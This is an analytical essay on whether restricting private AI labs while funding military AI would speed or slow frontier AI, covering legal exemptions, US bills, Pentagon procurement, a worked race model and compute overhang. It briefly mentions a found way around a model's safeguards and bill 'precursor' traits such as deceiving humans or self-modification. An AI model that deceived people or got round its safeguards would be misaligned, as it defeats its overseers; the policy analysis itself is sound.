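# Whether restricting private AI labs while funding military AI would speed or slow the frontier

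## The policy in question and who builds frontier AI today

A government that restricts its private AI companies while funding its armed forces to keep building AI could speed or slow the arrival of the most advanced systems. Private companies now build nearly all of the most capable AI systems, especially the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, and the American armed forces have become eager users of them. Restricting the companies would slow or stop the people who do most of the work. A publicly funded military programme would replace some of that work, but it is uncertain how much, and how a rival state would react, whether China to an American policy or the United States to a Chinese one.

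The frontier is the most capable AI that exists at a given time, whoever built it and whether or not its builder has released it. In 2026 it included Mythos, a model that the American company Anthropic kept from general release because of its skill at finding weaknesses in software. Anthropic gave it only to selected technology companies and organisations that look after critical software. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* mentions reports from June that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence agency, was already using Mythos to look for vulnerabilities in Chinese networks.

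Selective restriction is a policy that limits private AI development but lets the state build the same kind of AI or funds it to do so. A military exemption is a clause or practice that excludes defence and intelligence work from a restriction on AI.

Such exemptions already exist in law. The European Union's AI Act excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever type of entity does the work (Article 2(3), quoted in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception*). *Recital 24*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, justifies the exclusion on the grounds that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states and that defence policy is subject to public international law. The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights has a similar clause, which also applies regardless of who carries out the activity, according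 to Opinio Juris's *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024). Because both exemptions depend on the purpose of the work, a private company under contract to a defence ministry can qualify. A selective restriction therefore need not mean that soldiers train models, since the same engineers might continue their work for a different customer.

These exemptions protect military AI less than they appear to, though. *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense* (Cheverton, 2025), an Atlantic Council paper sponsored by the company PrimerAI, calls their boundaries porous at best, because civilian and military users rely on the same technology. Rules on general-purpose models can change what defence buyers can get even where defence use is exempt. Because the EU Act's exemption includes the word "exclusively", a model that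 a company sells to both banks and armies stays under the Act for its business with the banks. The effect of an exemption therefore depends largely on whether it covers only the use of AI by armed forces or also the training of the largest models. If it covers only use, the military can deploy only what the restricted companies can still build.

In the United States, the two halves of the policy have so far come from opposite political camps. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban superintelligence, broadly AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across many fields, and to pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applies the ban to every "person or entity" and lists no military exemption. The same month, President Trump promised not to hinder the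 industry and announced an "AI Force" modeled on the Space Force. He gave no budget for it and did not say whether it would have a military role, according to Zee News' *We cant lose to China*. Selective restriction would combine limits on private labs, as Sanders and Casar propose, with a military build-up that Trump has so far only hinted at.

### Frontier development and military use

Frontier development means training models that can do what no earlier model could, while military use means applying existing models to targeting, logistics, drones or routine office work. Funding military use does not necessarily advance the frontier, and a defence budget with "AI" in its headings may include very little frontier development.

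Much of the AI work that the American military shows in public is applied. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes a software agent, developed alongside soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division, that cut one cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15, and a chatbot that tells Army recruiters which waiver an applicant needs. Both tools rely on models and methods that already exist. Military AI can also change a battlefield without advancing the frontier. In the war between Russia and Ukraine, both sides deploy drones that can identify and destroy a target without explicit human permission, according to *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026).

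In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Superintelligence Office but did not change its mission, as UA.News reported in *Pentagon renames AI office the Superintelligence Office*. The new name is therefore not evidence of a programme to build the superintelligence that Sanders and Casar want to ban. The office's portfolio includes Maven, a platform for intelligence and targeting, and GenAI.mil, a portal that gives service members access to commercial models.

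The separation is not perfect. When an army pays for access to a commercial model, part of the money reaches the company that will train the next one. But restricting the company's research would limit how much that money could advance its models.

### Who builds the frontier

In late 2026, a few American companies build frontier AI. The main ones are Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and Google, which makes Gemini. Elon Musk's xAI competes with them with Grok. Epoch AI, a research organisation that rates models on a common scale of capability, found that every frontier model since 2023 had come from the United States and that Chinese models were seven months behind on average.

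Universities now build few notable AI models on their own. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* counted 95 notable models from 2025, 87 of them from industry alone and one from academia alone. OpenAI led with 19, followed by Google with 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba with 11. The United States had 50 and China 30, though the web edition, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, gives 59 and 35. "Notable" is a looser standard than "frontier", since a model can qualify by citations or historical interest, so these counts are better evidence of where the work happens than of who is ahead. Funding is also lopsided. Stanford HAI puts American private investment at $285.9 billion in 2025 alone, compared with about $20.4 billion in federal contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024.

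A secret military model would not show up in any of these counts, so the Pentagon's purchases are better evidence that it has no frontier model of its own. It runs commercial models in its classified systems and on GenAI.mil, which had almost 1.7 million users by July, according to Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*. Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, told reporters in September that the department had been wrong to rely on a single company's model, because the supplier might have fallen behind the frontier. His remedy was to buy from several companies. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, also quotes an unnamed official who says that work that takes four hours on government systems takes 20 minutes with Claude at home. That is one person's estimate,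 and it concerns the tools around the model as much as the model, but it suggests that the department is still catching up with its suppliers.

The public record on China is thinner. The Cairo Review finds no evidence of deep involvement by Chinese AI labs in the country's military industry, in contrast to Anthropic and OpenAI. This is limited evidence, since a Chinese company has little reason to advertise defence work. Still, the leading Chinese developers are companies too, with commercial customers and staff who could leave.

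### What a government can do to its companies

A government that wants to hold companies back, or to draw them into its own service, has six main means.

- Law: a legislature forbids or caps a kind of AI and attaches penalties, which in the Sanders and Casar bill run to 20 years in prison.
- Licensing: a company may go ahead only once an agency approves, as the same bill would require before anyone deploys an advanced system.
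- Informal requests: officials ask and companies comply without a legal duty, as with the voluntary 30-day channel that an executive order of June 2026 opened for showing new models to the government before release.
- Procurement: the state sets conditions as a customer and shuts out sellers who refuse them.
- Compulsory orders: the executive directs companies under powers it already holds, as President Biden did in 2023 when he used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers of powerful models report their safety tests.
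- Ownership: the state takes a share in a company, as the Trump administration did with the chipmaker Intel, or takes the company over.

They differ a great deal in how likely they are. The Sanders and Casar bill faces long odds in a Republican Congress, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Procurement has already produced a serious conflict. Anthropic wanted its contract to bar the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on "all lawful purposes" and designated the company a supply chain risk. By September the two sides were in court, and the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work to other vendors, in Michael's estimate. Yet a seller that the state needs can still set some terms. OpenAI's defence contracts also ban mass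 domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Other cases are hard to place on the list. In 2026 the US government ordered a temporary restriction on access to Fable 5, Anthropic's public version of Mythos, after learning of a way around its safeguards. The Cairo Review describes a process that cloud providers, labs, intelligence agencies and White House officials improvised without settling who had the authority to delay a release. It predicts that Washington will move in stages, from mandatory reporting to conditions on training and release and then to classified development, and will consider outright nationalisation only if those measures fail or a crisis occurs.

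Beijing starts from a stronger position because it can act through model registration, the allocation of computing power, procurement and partnerships with state-owned enterprises, so it has less need to seize a company. A takeover could also drive away a lab's best researchers, and the lab could then fall behind even with privileged access to state computing power. Steering through these other channels is easy to miss from outside because a lab can change direction without changing owners.

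### The dispute over "arms race"

American officials describe AI development as a race, and many mean a military one. The White House called its 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said that military AI will be a race in which "speed wins", and Chuck Schumer, who leads the Democrats in the Senate, has warned that a country behind in AI will fall behind everywhere. The head of the Pentagon's renamed AI office says it aims for "decisive military superiority across every domain" (quoted in The Vanguard USA, *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*, 2026). The reasoning is that whoever leads will set the standards and collect the economic and military benefits, and that a country that pauses alone may come to depend on a rival's systems.

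Arbel and Tokson, two American law professors, reject the description. The space race had a clear endpoint in the Moon landing, but military AI is a continuing accumulation of capabilities, and the only lasting way to "win" would be to conquer the rival or permanently cripple its research. Leads also erode. OpenAI kept quiet about the methods behind o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, but its release in September 2024 showed that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later. Arbel and Tokson concede that leads in stealth aircraft and advanced chipmaking have lasted for decades, because they depend on factories and craft knowledge that rivals can't download.

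The hardest case for their argument is AI that improves itself, because a small lead might compound into a permanent one. They expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent that. They may be right, but this part of their argument has aged least well. Within weeks of their article, Anthropic published an essay on how close its models were coming to improving themselves without human help. If that process runs fast enough, the race would have something like a finish line.

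Another objection to the arms race metaphor is that the main competitors in AI are companies. Governments drove the nuclear arms race, but the great majority of AI breakthroughs come from industry, as Responsible Statecraft points out in *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*. OpenAI competes with Google for customers whatever the US and Chinese governments do. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) examines how the metaphor is used rather than whether it fits, and describes companies and politicians in both countries invoking the race as a reason to drop safety rules.

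Specialists in international security also disagree about what a race is. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) uses no common definition, and its contributors disagree about whether speed is the danger. Sarah Kreps thinks a fast and open race could be safer, since a long period of doubt about what the other side has invites miscalculation. Miles Brundage thinks speed makes companies and states cut corners. Karl Mueller's contribution bears most directly on selective restriction, because it emphasizes what leaders believe about a rival's AI, whether or not it is true. A government that believes it is in an arms race will fund its military accordingly, and its rival will see the funding.

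The critics have a strong case about the present. Companies do most of the frontier development, mainly for commercial reasons. But the critics' second objection would be much weaker under the policy in question. A state that restricted its companies and gave frontier development to its armed forces would replace commercial competition with a government programme, and "arms race" would then be a fairer description than it is now.

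## Four effects that decide whether the frontier speeds up or slows

Four effects together decide whether a selective restriction brings the most capable AI sooner or later.

- Lost private work is the progress that the restricted companies would have made and now do not.
- State replacement is the part of that loss that a government programme makes good.
- The rival's change of effort is whatever the other country does differently in response. It may build faster, because it sees a threat or an opening, or it may restrain its own companies too.
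- The rival's loss of drafting follows from the leader's slower pace. Drafting is the extra speed that a follower gets by learning from, copying or stealing from the leader, and a slower leader leaves less to copy.

How much private work a restriction prevents depends on its form. One option in *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is a cap on how capable a company's models may be. Another is to let companies use an AI model in their own research only after a delay, perhaps nine months from the end of its training. Engineers working with nine-month-old AI would still make progress, whereas a cap would hold a company's models at a fixed level until the government raised it.

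Many proposals limit computing power, or "compute", which companies need both to train models and to run the experiments that lead to better ones. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) measures progress by time horizon, which is how long a person would need for the tasks a model can complete. In its theoretical model, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of time horizons. To test the theory, the paper compares larger and smaller models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and finds that time horizon rises with training compute at about the same steady rate in both. This supports the part of the theory about training compute. The comparison cannot show how much more slowly companies would find new methods if they had less compute for experiments, because models within a family share their methods.

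A one-time cut in compute sets a country back less than its size suggests. The Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years. On that scale, a country that gave up half its compute would fall back by roughly four to seven months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues more generally that because each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute the last one took, American labs could give up a large share of their compute and lose less ground than expected. But a lasting cut also means fewer experiments every month, so the loss keeps growing.

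State-funded work could in principle replace anywhere from none to more than all of the progress lost by restricting private labs. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers a related plan, merging all Western efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human abilities across the board). Pooled compute would speed up a single project, while bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas would slow it down, and Forethought cannot say which effect would be larger. It also expects that China might speed up in response.

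A foreign rival that sees a military build-up may spend more and still progress more slowly, because it no longer has a leader to follow. ChinaTalk calls following a leader "drafting" and estimates that without it China's lag behind the United States would roughly double, to 13 or 14 months. A state programme might do little to restore that help, because rivals can buy access to a commercial model and train on its answers but would have to steal a classified one.

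### Why a rival's extra effort may not count

The most advanced developer sets the frontier, so work by other developers doesn't advance it until one of them overtakes the leader. If a rival doubles its budget but stays behind, the frontier moves no faster, though the spending may matter a great deal for the balance of power in the meantime.

The effect of a restriction at home on the frontier therefore depends on whether it would make a rival try harder, how far behind the rival starts, how fast it gains and how long it can keep up that pace.

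### A worked example

Suppose country A leads country B by seven months, the average lag of Chinese models behind American ones. A frontier-month is the progress the frontier made in one month before the restriction. The restriction cuts the pace of A's companies from 1 frontier-month a month to 0.6. A state programme adds 0.1, which replaces a quarter of the loss and leaves A at 0.7. All the numbers except the seven-month gap are illustrative.

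The count starts when the restriction begins, with A at 0 and B at minus 7. Without a restriction, A and the frontier would both reach 36 at month 36. "The old path" below means this line.

If B keeps advancing by 1 a month, it gains 0.3 a month on A and overtakes it after about 23 months. At month 36, B is at 29 and A is at 25.2, so the frontier is at 29 instead of 36. The shortfall never exceeds seven, however long or severe the restriction is, because B reaches each level seven months after A would have reached it without the restriction. If A stopped altogether, B would overtake it sooner.

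If B loses drafting and slows to 0.8, it gains only 0.1 a month on A and needs 70 months to catch up. At month 36 A still leads, at 25.2, and the frontier is almost 11 months short and falling further behind. At any speed below about 0.89, B would still be behind A at month 36 and the frontier would still be at 25.2, whether B slowed because it copied the restraint or only because it lost its leader.

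If B speeds up to 1.2, it catches A at month 14, when both stand at 9.8 and the frontier is 4.2 behind the old path. B then gains 0.2 a month on the old path and passes it at month 35. From then on, the policy has sped up the frontier, but for nearly three years before that, the best AI in the world was less capable than it would otherwise have been.

| Case | A's speed | B's speed | B overtakes A | Frontier at month 36 | Frontier passes the old path |
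|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 1.0 | 1.0 | never | 36 | does not apply |
| B keeps its pace | 0.7 | 1.0 | month 23 | 29 | never |
| B loses drafting | 0.7 | 0.8 | month 70 | 25.2 | never |
| B speeds up | 0.7 | 1.2 | month 14 | 36.2 | month 35 |
| B speeds up by half as much | 0.7 | 1.1 | month 18 | 32.6 | month 70 |

The frontier can end up ahead of the old path in two ways. First, the state programme could outpace the companies it replaced, which here means adding more than 0.4 a month. A would then move faster than before from the first month, whatever B did. Second, B could move faster than the old frontier for long enough to make up its deficit.

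"Long enough" means 35 months, which is the gap of seven divided by 0.2, the amount by which B's speed exceeds 1. A's speed under the restriction does not affect this figure. Month 35 is also when B, at 1.2, would have overtaken an A that had never restricted anyone. Restraint at home therefore speeds up AI only if it causes B to accelerate. If B would have accelerated anyway, the restriction only reduces progress in the months before month 35.

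The result is very sensitive to B's speed. If B moves at 1.1 instead of 1.2, it passes the old path at month 70 instead of month 35. B must also keep up its speed after it takes the lead, when it has no one ahead to learn from. If it reached 1.2 partly by copying A and slowed to 1 after overtaking A at month 14, the frontier would stay 4.2 months behind the old path.

The example describes a harsh restriction. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the safety rules under discussion would set the United States back by perhaps 1 or 2 per cent. If A lost 2 per cent of its speed and had no state programme, while B kept a speed of 1, B would need 350 months to catch up, and the frontier would stand at 35.3 at month 36. Testing and reporting duties alone therefore do not produce the dramatic cases in the table, though a ban or a hard cap might.

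The weakest assumption is that each developer's speed is constant. If AI takes over more of AI research, a developer's speed will rise with the capability of its models, and an early loss of progress will lead to a larger loss later.

### Chips that pile up during a restriction

The example also assumes that the restriction never ends. If it does end, the companies may by then own far more chips than they were allowed to train on, and they could use them all at once. *Cruxes for overhang*, from the research group AI Impacts, calls the gap between the training compute labs use and what they could use without restrictions an overhang.

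A company could accumulate a lot of compute during a restriction. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that such spending grows fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. The stock of chips grows more slowly. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* put the growth of OpenAI's stock at about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a company would end a three-year restriction with more than ten times the compute it started with. If a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, the added compute could in theory make up the whole 11-month shortfall in the case where A still leads.

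In practice it would probably make up less of the lost progress. The companies would have missed three years of large experiments, and a big training run takes months even with plenty of chips. AI Impacts leaves open whether a lab that resumes bigger training runs would catch up to where it would have been or just return to its old rate of progress from a lower starting point. The burst of fast progress that people fear from an overhang would happen only if the lab caught up.

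Whether the pile forms at all depends on what the companies do with their chips in the meantime. In August 2026, the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP) proposed that any slowdown of automated AI research should steer chips and staff towards serving customers and safety work. That would limit the cost to the economy, but it would also keep the chips in place, and many chips that serve customers could later train a new model. To prevent this, Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* (October 2026) proposes halting production of chips that can train frontier models, allowing chips that can only run approved models, and phasing out the old stock so that it could not be used in a new race.

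Even without such a rule, investors might keep chips from piling up. The pseudonymous forum post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that AI progress depends on investment momentum that would be hard to restart after a pause. The post offers little evidence, but the mechanism is plausible. A company that expects a ban to last ten years has little reason to order training chips, while one that expects it to last a year has good reason to keep its place in the queue for them. Short or shaky restrictions are therefore the most likely to end in a burst.

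The historical evidence is mixed. AI Impacts looked for overhangs in other technologies and concluded that there were none. One reader objected that many of those technologies were limited by research, whereas AI may be limited by compute, which keeps getting cheaper during a pause. AI's recent history gives this objection some support. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) attributes the fast pace since 2022 partly to an industry that was already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could switch quickly to AI. The world's supply of AI compute has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022. No government had held that chipmaking capacity back, but the growth shows how quickly AI developers can put available hardware to use.

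How a restriction ends also matters. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, an essay from June 2026, recommends controls that a government can adjust as evidence comes in. Lifting a cap in steps would release the stored compute gradually. Under a selective restriction, unlike a general pause, the state could buy or requisition the idle chips. This would speed up the state programme during the restriction and leave the companies with fewer stored chips afterwards.

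### Slowing one company among several

The example treats each country as a single runner, but the United States has several companies close together at the front. The rule of the maximum also applies among them. A slowdown at the leading company delays the frontier by at most that company's lead over the next one, and a slowdown at another company doesn't delay it at all.

The companies know that whenever one of them holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over its customers, investors and researchers (Rodriguez, 2026, *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*). OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks in 2026 after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking, but such pauses are rare.

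A larger case came on 30 November 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls the delay very substantial, because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That small gap is a good measure of how much the delay set Anthropic back, but it also makes the delay less important for the frontier. If Anthropic had been one month ahead of the next company, a six-week delay would have set the frontier back by one month at most.

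The AI Futures Project estimated a much smaller effect a day later. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the group's model, the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, and adds that this is probably a slight underestimate. Lifland attributes the small effect to Anthropic's continued research and development, rather than to rivals making up for the slowdown. Anthropic delayed a pretraining run, but its researchers can keep looking for better methods with the help of the models they already have. The new run therefore starts six weeks late but from a better position.

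The same group also estimated the effect of another of Amodei's proposals, a waiting period during which a company may not use a newly trained model to develop the next one. Anthropic will try this for 14 days with each new frontier model. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. So two-week waits repeated with each model slow progress more than a single six-week delay, because each late start holds up the research that leads to the next model.

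Even so, the delays stay modest. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's latest forecasting model and finds that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. During the wait, researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. All these figures come from one family of forecasting models, so they don't independently confirm each other. The estimate of two to three days also covers only the pretraining delay. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, according to *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur), and that could slow its other research.

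The effect of a restriction therefore depends on how many companies it binds and which work it stops. If a defence ministry shuts out one supplier, the next company is only weeks or months behind. If a law binds every company at home, the closest competitor left is the foreign rival, which is seven months behind in the example. But if the law stops only the large training runs and lets the research around them continue, the companies may at first lose much less than 40 per cent of their speed.

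## The argument that restricting companies leads to a military programme

A government programme that outpaced the companies it replaced would speed up the frontier from its first month, whatever a rival did. Some critics of AI regulation expect campaigns for regulation to end in military development of this kind. Their argument has four premises:

1. Campaigners persuade a government that AI is dangerous and will decide which countries are powerful.
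2. The government restricts private companies but spares its own armed forces and intelligence agencies.
3. It pays for military development of AI.
4. The military programme advances the frontier faster than the companies would have.

If all four are true, people who campaign to slow AI down end up speeding it up. Three writers have made influential versions of the argument, but only Ben Landau-Taylor expects AI research to speed up as a result. The other two object to regulation mainly for other reasons.

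### Three versions of the argument

In *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, Maxwell Tabarrok (2024) argues that limits on private companies won't stop governments from racing to put AI into their armed forces, just as governments cracked down on civilian nuclear power while they built nuclear weapons. Weapons give governments power over rivals, but he expects them to neglect the risk of a global catastrophe because most of the harm would fall outside any one country's borders and after the next election. He also expects them to train larger models. He thinks government control would probably slow AI progress overall, but that the uses he fears most, such as autonomous weapons, would speed up relative to the useful ones.

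Tabarrok also doubts that campaigners can control what lawmakers learn from them. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on the threat superhuman AI poses to humanity, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. A larger example is the National Environmental Policy Act, a major victory for the American environmental movement of the 1970s. Oil and gas projects have exemptions from its reviews that solar and wind farms lack, so the law now slows the move away from fossil fuels.

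The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn uses the same example in *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, a set of short stories meant to illustrate patterns rather than predict events. In one, an imaginary federal agency that must approve large uses of computing power keeps rejecting a small team's requests to run a harmless experiment on how AI models work inside, but approves requests from the defence contractors Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. The story mentions no legal exemption for the contractors. The regulators see them as national assets, have known them for years and wrote the rules with their kind of request in mind. A government could easily favour its military suppliers in this way without deciding to.

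In another of 1a3orn's stories, which involves no military programme, a frightened United States shuts down its AI labs. Some of its researchers leave for India and Australia, while China, India and others carry on. The ban still delays the frontier, because foreign developers take one to four years to fill the gap. By then the world is back where it was before the ban, except that more of the work takes place in countries that care less about safety.

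Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, argues that restricting private AI companies would probably lead to a military programme and speed up AI development. He says that whenever the US government has become convinced of a powerful new technology's importance in the past hundred years, it has pushed research and development for military purposes. If campaigners convince the government that AI is the key to the future and too dangerous for private companies, he expects it to take over the research, most likely through the military and with the same researchers.

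His evidence is that warnings about AI have already drawn people into building it. Peter Thiel donated to an institute founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of the view that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. Thiel, the first investor in the AI lab DeepMind, met its founder at one of the institute's events. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a conference on the subject and helped found OpenAI months later. These links show that the warnings reached founders and investors, but not how much later the same research would have happened without them.

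Landau-Taylor also concedes that an earlier version of his forecast was partly wrong. In 2013 he told leaders of Yudkowsky's movement that publicity about AI could speed up the research they feared. He and others then imagined a contest with foreign projects on the scale of the space race, but American companies ended up competing for profit instead. He is again forecasting a state project, so his earlier error counts somewhat against the new forecast.

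The proposed mechanism is also incomplete, because moving the same people from a company to a military laboratory does not make them work faster. Any acceleration would have to come from extra money, computing power or urgency, and Landau-Taylor estimates none of these.

More importantly, in his account progress speeds up because the government is persuaded of AI's importance, and restricting companies is almost a side effect. A persuaded government could fund military AI and leave the companies alone, and both would then push the frontier forward. Restricting the companies would probably slow progress compared with that outcome. His argument is therefore stronger against advertising AI's power than against limiting AI companies.

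### Replies from other forum users

Tabarrok's post drew objections to different premises on two discussion sites where many people worry about AI risk. On the Effective Altruism Forum, David Mathers objected that Tabarrok treated government involvement as a single dial. A government can leave OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic almost unregulated and still spend heavily on military AI, so fear of militarisation is no reason to oppose limits on the companies. On LessWrong, the commenter quetzal_rainbow asked how a lack of regulation was supposed to keep governments away from AI, and suggested that anyone who feared bad government projects should want rules that prohibit them.

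Mathers also argued that where companies do the basic science for commercial reasons, any rule that slows them will slow military AI too, whether or not the government intends it. This argument holds as long as armies depend on commercial models, as the American army does in 2026. It would fail if the rule let companies keep training models under defence contracts.

In another reply, a commenter called tlevin accused Tabarrok of confusing the claim that governments will regulate AI badly by default with the claim that campaigning for specific rules does harm. Tabarrok answered that specific campaigns can backfire too, since the environmentalists of the 1970s got the powers they asked for and governments later used those powers for other purposes. In response, tlevin said that such failures would support Tabarrok's argument only if they were more numerous or more relevant to AI than the rules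 that had worked, such as the Clean Air Act and the bans on leaded gasoline and ozone-depleting chemicals. Neither counted cases systematically. Their examples are also weak evidence about whether a government would exempt itself from limits on AI, because none involves a technology that armies were racing to acquire.

The exchange came closest to addressing selective restriction in a discussion between a commenter called Rudi C and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who later founded the AI Futures Project. Rudi C thought the regulatory debate favoured a selective pause in which centralised powers would carry on, "even if slower due to their inherent inefficiencies", and was more worried that a state would be totalitarian than that it would move fast. Kokotajlo replied that most people who push for a pause oppose a selective one and want the pause to apply to the leading big labs.

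Kokotajlo, however, was answering a slightly different objection. He was worried about a selective pause that spared the largest companies, because an industry can come to control its own regulator. The rules he preferred would also apply to governments. At a minimum, developers would have to tell the public what their internal systems can do, so that nobody could run a secret project to build human-level AI. The strictest version would put all such research in a single United Nations project that many countries could inspect.

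1a3orn has the stronger argument here, because legislatures do not necessarily pass what advocates want. In the story about computing permits, a character points out that an agency created by a coalition with contradictory goals has procedures rather than a purpose. A campaign for a general pause could help create such an agency and then lose the argument over whom it exempts. But Tabarrok and Rudi C both side with those who expect the frontier to slow, since each thinks that governments would develop AI more slowly than companies do. They disagree with advocates of a pause mainly about who would hold the technology.

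### What laws and bills exempt

Some campaigners have ruled out a military exemption. In a March 2023 *Time* article, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Landau-Taylor considers this programme impossible to carry out and ruinous for liberty, but grants that it would reduce the danger somewhat if all its assumptions were right. He mainly criticises the piecemeal regulation that most of the movement pursues.

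The European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention support the claim that governments exempt their own military work, but not the claim that they severely restrict companies at the same time. The convention excludes national defence entirely and lets each country decide whether to apply it to national security work, on the understanding that such work respects international law. The AI Act requires developers of the largest models to test them and report serious incidents, but it does not limit the models' capabilities. The convention is in one respect stricter with states than with companies, because outside defence and national security it applies directly to public authorities but gives each country some choice in how to address private firms.

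The American bill to ban superintelligence would severely restrict companies, but it is much less clear whether it would spare the state. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders announced on 3 September 2026 that "no person or entity" could develop or deploy such systems. The same phrase appears in the one-page summary from Sanders and Casar and in the release of 23 September, which Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprints. The phrase may not cover the federal government, because American courts normally presume that "person" in a federal statute excludes it. The Supreme Court relied on this presumption in 2019, when it held that the Postal Service was not a "person" who could challenge a patent in certain patent office proceedings. No equally settled rule covers "entity", and neither the summary nor the release defines it.

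The rest of the summary contains evidence both for and against the bill covering government agencies. The penalties are prison for persons and the "corporate death penalty" for entities, neither of which suits the NSA. The new AI department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as "unauthorized cyberattacks", which leaves room for attacks the government has authorised. On the other hand, the department would monitor frontier systems at every stage, with no stated exception for classified ones. The United States would also work to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world, and it would be awkward to ask this of China while American agencies were building superintelligence themselves.

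The question matters well before anyone approaches superintelligence, because the bill would also ban systems with "precursor" traits, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These traits include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. A military or intelligence agency might well want a system with some of them.

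Congress could settle whether the ban covers federal agencies by defining "person" to include them. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 does this for all government agencies except the commission that Congress had put in charge of nuclear work. Without such a definition, a court could exempt federal agencies from the ban, creating a selective restriction that its sponsors never proposed. The European exemption depends on the purpose of the work, so a company can build a military system for a defence ministry. The American presumption, however, protects the government itself, so unless courts extended it to contractors, federal agencies could build superintelligence only with their own staff and machines. They currently rely on models from the companies that the bill would stop.

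Other American bills would restrict the military directly. Senator Adam Schiff's HALO Act would give a human commander the final say over what an autonomous weapon does and require detailed records of how the military chose its targets, according to Gizmodo's *Democrats Want a Military AI Restriction Law Following Anthropic’s Pentagon Fallout*. In June, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a bill on the "secure and accountable use" of AI by the Defense Department (U.S. Senate's *S. 4656* (2026)). Schiff's bill governs how the armed forces use AI, so it would leave them free to train larger models. Still, both bills are evidence against a simple version of the argument, which assumes that politicians who distrust AI companies trust the military.

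The rules with the broadest support are also the mildest. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a bipartisan discussion draft from June 2026, would require the largest developers to publish safety plans, undergo outside audits twice a year and report critical incidents, with fines of up to $1 million a day (Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Such requirements would slow the companies only slightly, so a military programme would have little lost progress to make up.

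### Military demand without a restriction

The US armed forces' demand for AI has risen steeply without a restriction on private companies. If such restrictions were what drove governments to military AI, demand should have stayed modest. On 9 January 2026, when no federal law capped private AI development, the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, issued three coordinated memoranda. They set what Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) calls a "wartime-speed" agenda for AI, data and innovation. The main memorandum (Department of War, 2026) opens under the heading "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance".

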